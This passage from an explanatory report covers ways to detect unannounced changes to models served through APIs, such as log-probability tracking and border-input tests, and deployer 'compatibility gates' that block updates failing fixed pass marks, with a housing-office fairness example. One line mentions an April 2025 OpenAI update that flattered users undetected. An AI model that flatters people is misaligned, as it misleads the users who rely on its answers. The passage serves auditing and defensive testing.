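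*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found weaknesses in this approach. The test usually missed the switch to less precise weights on smaller models. It could also report a difference between two copies of the same model because their hosts used different serving software. That is a false alarm for a customer who is only checking whether the host is running the right weights. But it may be useful to someone checking whether the answers have changed, since the bugs that affected Claude in August 2025 were also in the serving software.

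Repeating such a test every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. The researchers send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which some endpoints provide. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and check whether the averages have shifted. Because training usually alters all of a model's weights, even this meaningless prompt can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose.

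The method works only if the provider returns these probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter did. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces *B3IT*, which needs only the reply itself. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even when a model is set to always choose its most likely token, it sometimes begins its reply to such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the weights is enough to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

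To find border inputs, the researchers send thousands of very short prompts three times each and keep those that get different replies across the three tries. They found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They record 50 replies to each of up to five border inputs, and later check each input with three new requests.

The number of requests determines how often the method makes mistakes. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all match 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time without any change to the model, so a single border input would cause far too many false alarms. With ten replies, the rate falls to about 0.2%. The researchers used several inputs to reduce the problem, and in their study of live endpoints they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Missed changes are much less likely than false alarms. If an update makes the model always give one of the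 two tokens, a simple comparison will miss it only if all 50 original replies were that same token.

| | Comparing samples of answers | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | Whole answers | Probabilities of the first token | The first token |
| Cost of hourly tests for a year | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Accuracy on small changes | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Results on commercial endpoints | 11 of 31 differed from Meta's weights | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months | 8 changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days |

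The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. Accuracy is the probability that the method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures come from tests on slightly different sets of models, and the small difference between the last two methods means little. Comparing whole answers did worse here than in Gao and colleagues' study, mainly because many of the changes were much smaller, some just a single step of extra training. An adapted version of that method reached an accuracy of 0.88 for $67 a year.

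Nobody can confirm most of the changes these methods found on commercial endpoints. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four hosts and providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so publishing a model's weights doesn't ensure hosts will serve it unchanged. The method found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints.

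One of the eight changes that B3IT detected has a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, as it had announced in its changelog, Together AI began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin accepts that small changes are fine but argues that companies should always disclose them so that customers can check whether their own uses are affected.

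These methods can show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. A harmless hardware change may trigger an alert, while a new filter that blocks conversations about self-harm may not affect the reply to the test prompt "x". Providers could also recognise the test requests and treat them differently, although that would damage their reputation if anyone found out. The methods also need an API, so they can't directly monitor what people see in a chatbot app.

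These tests are mainly useful as a cheap way to detect when a more thorough test is needed. A consumer group could monitor hundreds of endpoints for less than the price of a few software subscriptions, though the contract terms that Abraham and Bucknall examined might make it hesitate. To measure negative flips after detecting a possible change, the group would also need the old version's answers. If that version is no longer available, the group would have to rely on answers saved before the change.

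### Blocking an update that fails

A deployer that learns of a new version in time can test it before switching. Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure that begins with a *production contract*, the deployer's list of requirements that the model must meet in its product. Despite the name, this isn't an agreement with the provider, who may not know it exists.

The deployer then groups its tests by risk and gives each group its own pass mark, so that a gain in one can't cancel out a loss in another. For a programming assistant, database code might have to pass more than 95% of its tests, including some it must never fail. Structured data might have to follow the required format every time, and the security tests might have to find no violations. A *compatibility gate* blocks the new version if it misses any of these limits. The deployer can then change its prompts, redesign part of the product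 or fall back on another model, and test again.

The housing office could use the same method with groups of people. Its gate might require that accuracy fall by no more than three percentage points for any applicant group. The update in the example would fail because it lowers accuracy for people writing in a second language from 80% to 70%, even though it raises the overall score by five points. Tests under the FDA's predetermined change control plans also have pass marks fixed in advance, but the FDA reviews those marks, while nobody outside the deployer has to review the deployer's own gate.

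Chishti and colleagues tested their approach by running 25 prompts, three to five times each, on seven Claude models. The prompts covered login functions, checks on incoming data, and structured output. Login and database functions mostly stayed stable across models, while structured output varied much more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that another program might not expect. An overall score for correct code could have hidden these problems.

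The trial was too small to show that gates work in practice. Most comparisons were between different models, such as the small Haiku and the large Opus, and few were between successive versions of one model. The researchers entered the prompts by hand on Claude's website, which doesn't identify the exact version in use. They chose the pass marks by intuition and had no systematic way of checking whether their prompts covered the important risks. They describe the trial as exploratory and list these problems as open questions.

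Rare failures are easy to miss when a test is run only a few times. A model that passes a security test five times out of five could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. A rule that allows "no violations" therefore means little unless it specifies the number of runs. A bank can pay for thousands of runs before each update, but a small charity with a chatbot probably can't.

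Gates also work only if the deployer can refuse the new version, so they don't help with changes to the software around a pinned model, which take effect immediately. For those changes, a deployer could run its tests regularly, or use log-probability tracking or B3IT to decide when to run them. It would then find a problem after it had affected some people, but perhaps within hours instead of weeks.

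### Decisions that tests can't make

The housing office found the harm to people writing in a second language only because someone had recorded the language of each application. Without that label, the 12 negative flips would have been scattered among the 60, and the update would have looked like a clear success. OpenAI had the same difficulty in April 2025, when none of its release checks measured flattery. Adding a test after each failure helps with the next update, but a new kind of harm will always affect some people before there is a test for it.

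A test set can also be wrong about what counts as a right answer. The office's staff agreed on which old applications were urgent. If they had always underestimated how dangerous damp housing is for children with asthma, the test would count a new version's better answers as negative flips when it recognised the danger. A family living in a damp flat might have pointed out the mistake, but an engineer checking the calculations would not have.

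Even with perfect data, statistical tests such as McNemar's can't determine how much harm the office should accept. The update gives correct results to 60 more people in the larger group and ten fewer in the smaller one. The office could release it because more people gain than lose, or hold it back because the losses fall on people who already find the system harder to use. It could also keep the old version for applications in a second language, which would protect those applicants but treat people differently based on the language they write in.

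Setting the three-point limit in the office's gate involves the same kind of judgement. A one-point limit would block more harmful updates, but it would also delay improvements for everyone else and cause more false alarms in small groups. The people who set the limit usually work for the provider or the deployer and bear few of the consequences if it is too high. An applicant whom the model wrongly ranks as non-urgent waits longer for a home and has no say in the limit unless the office asks applicants or someone who represents them.
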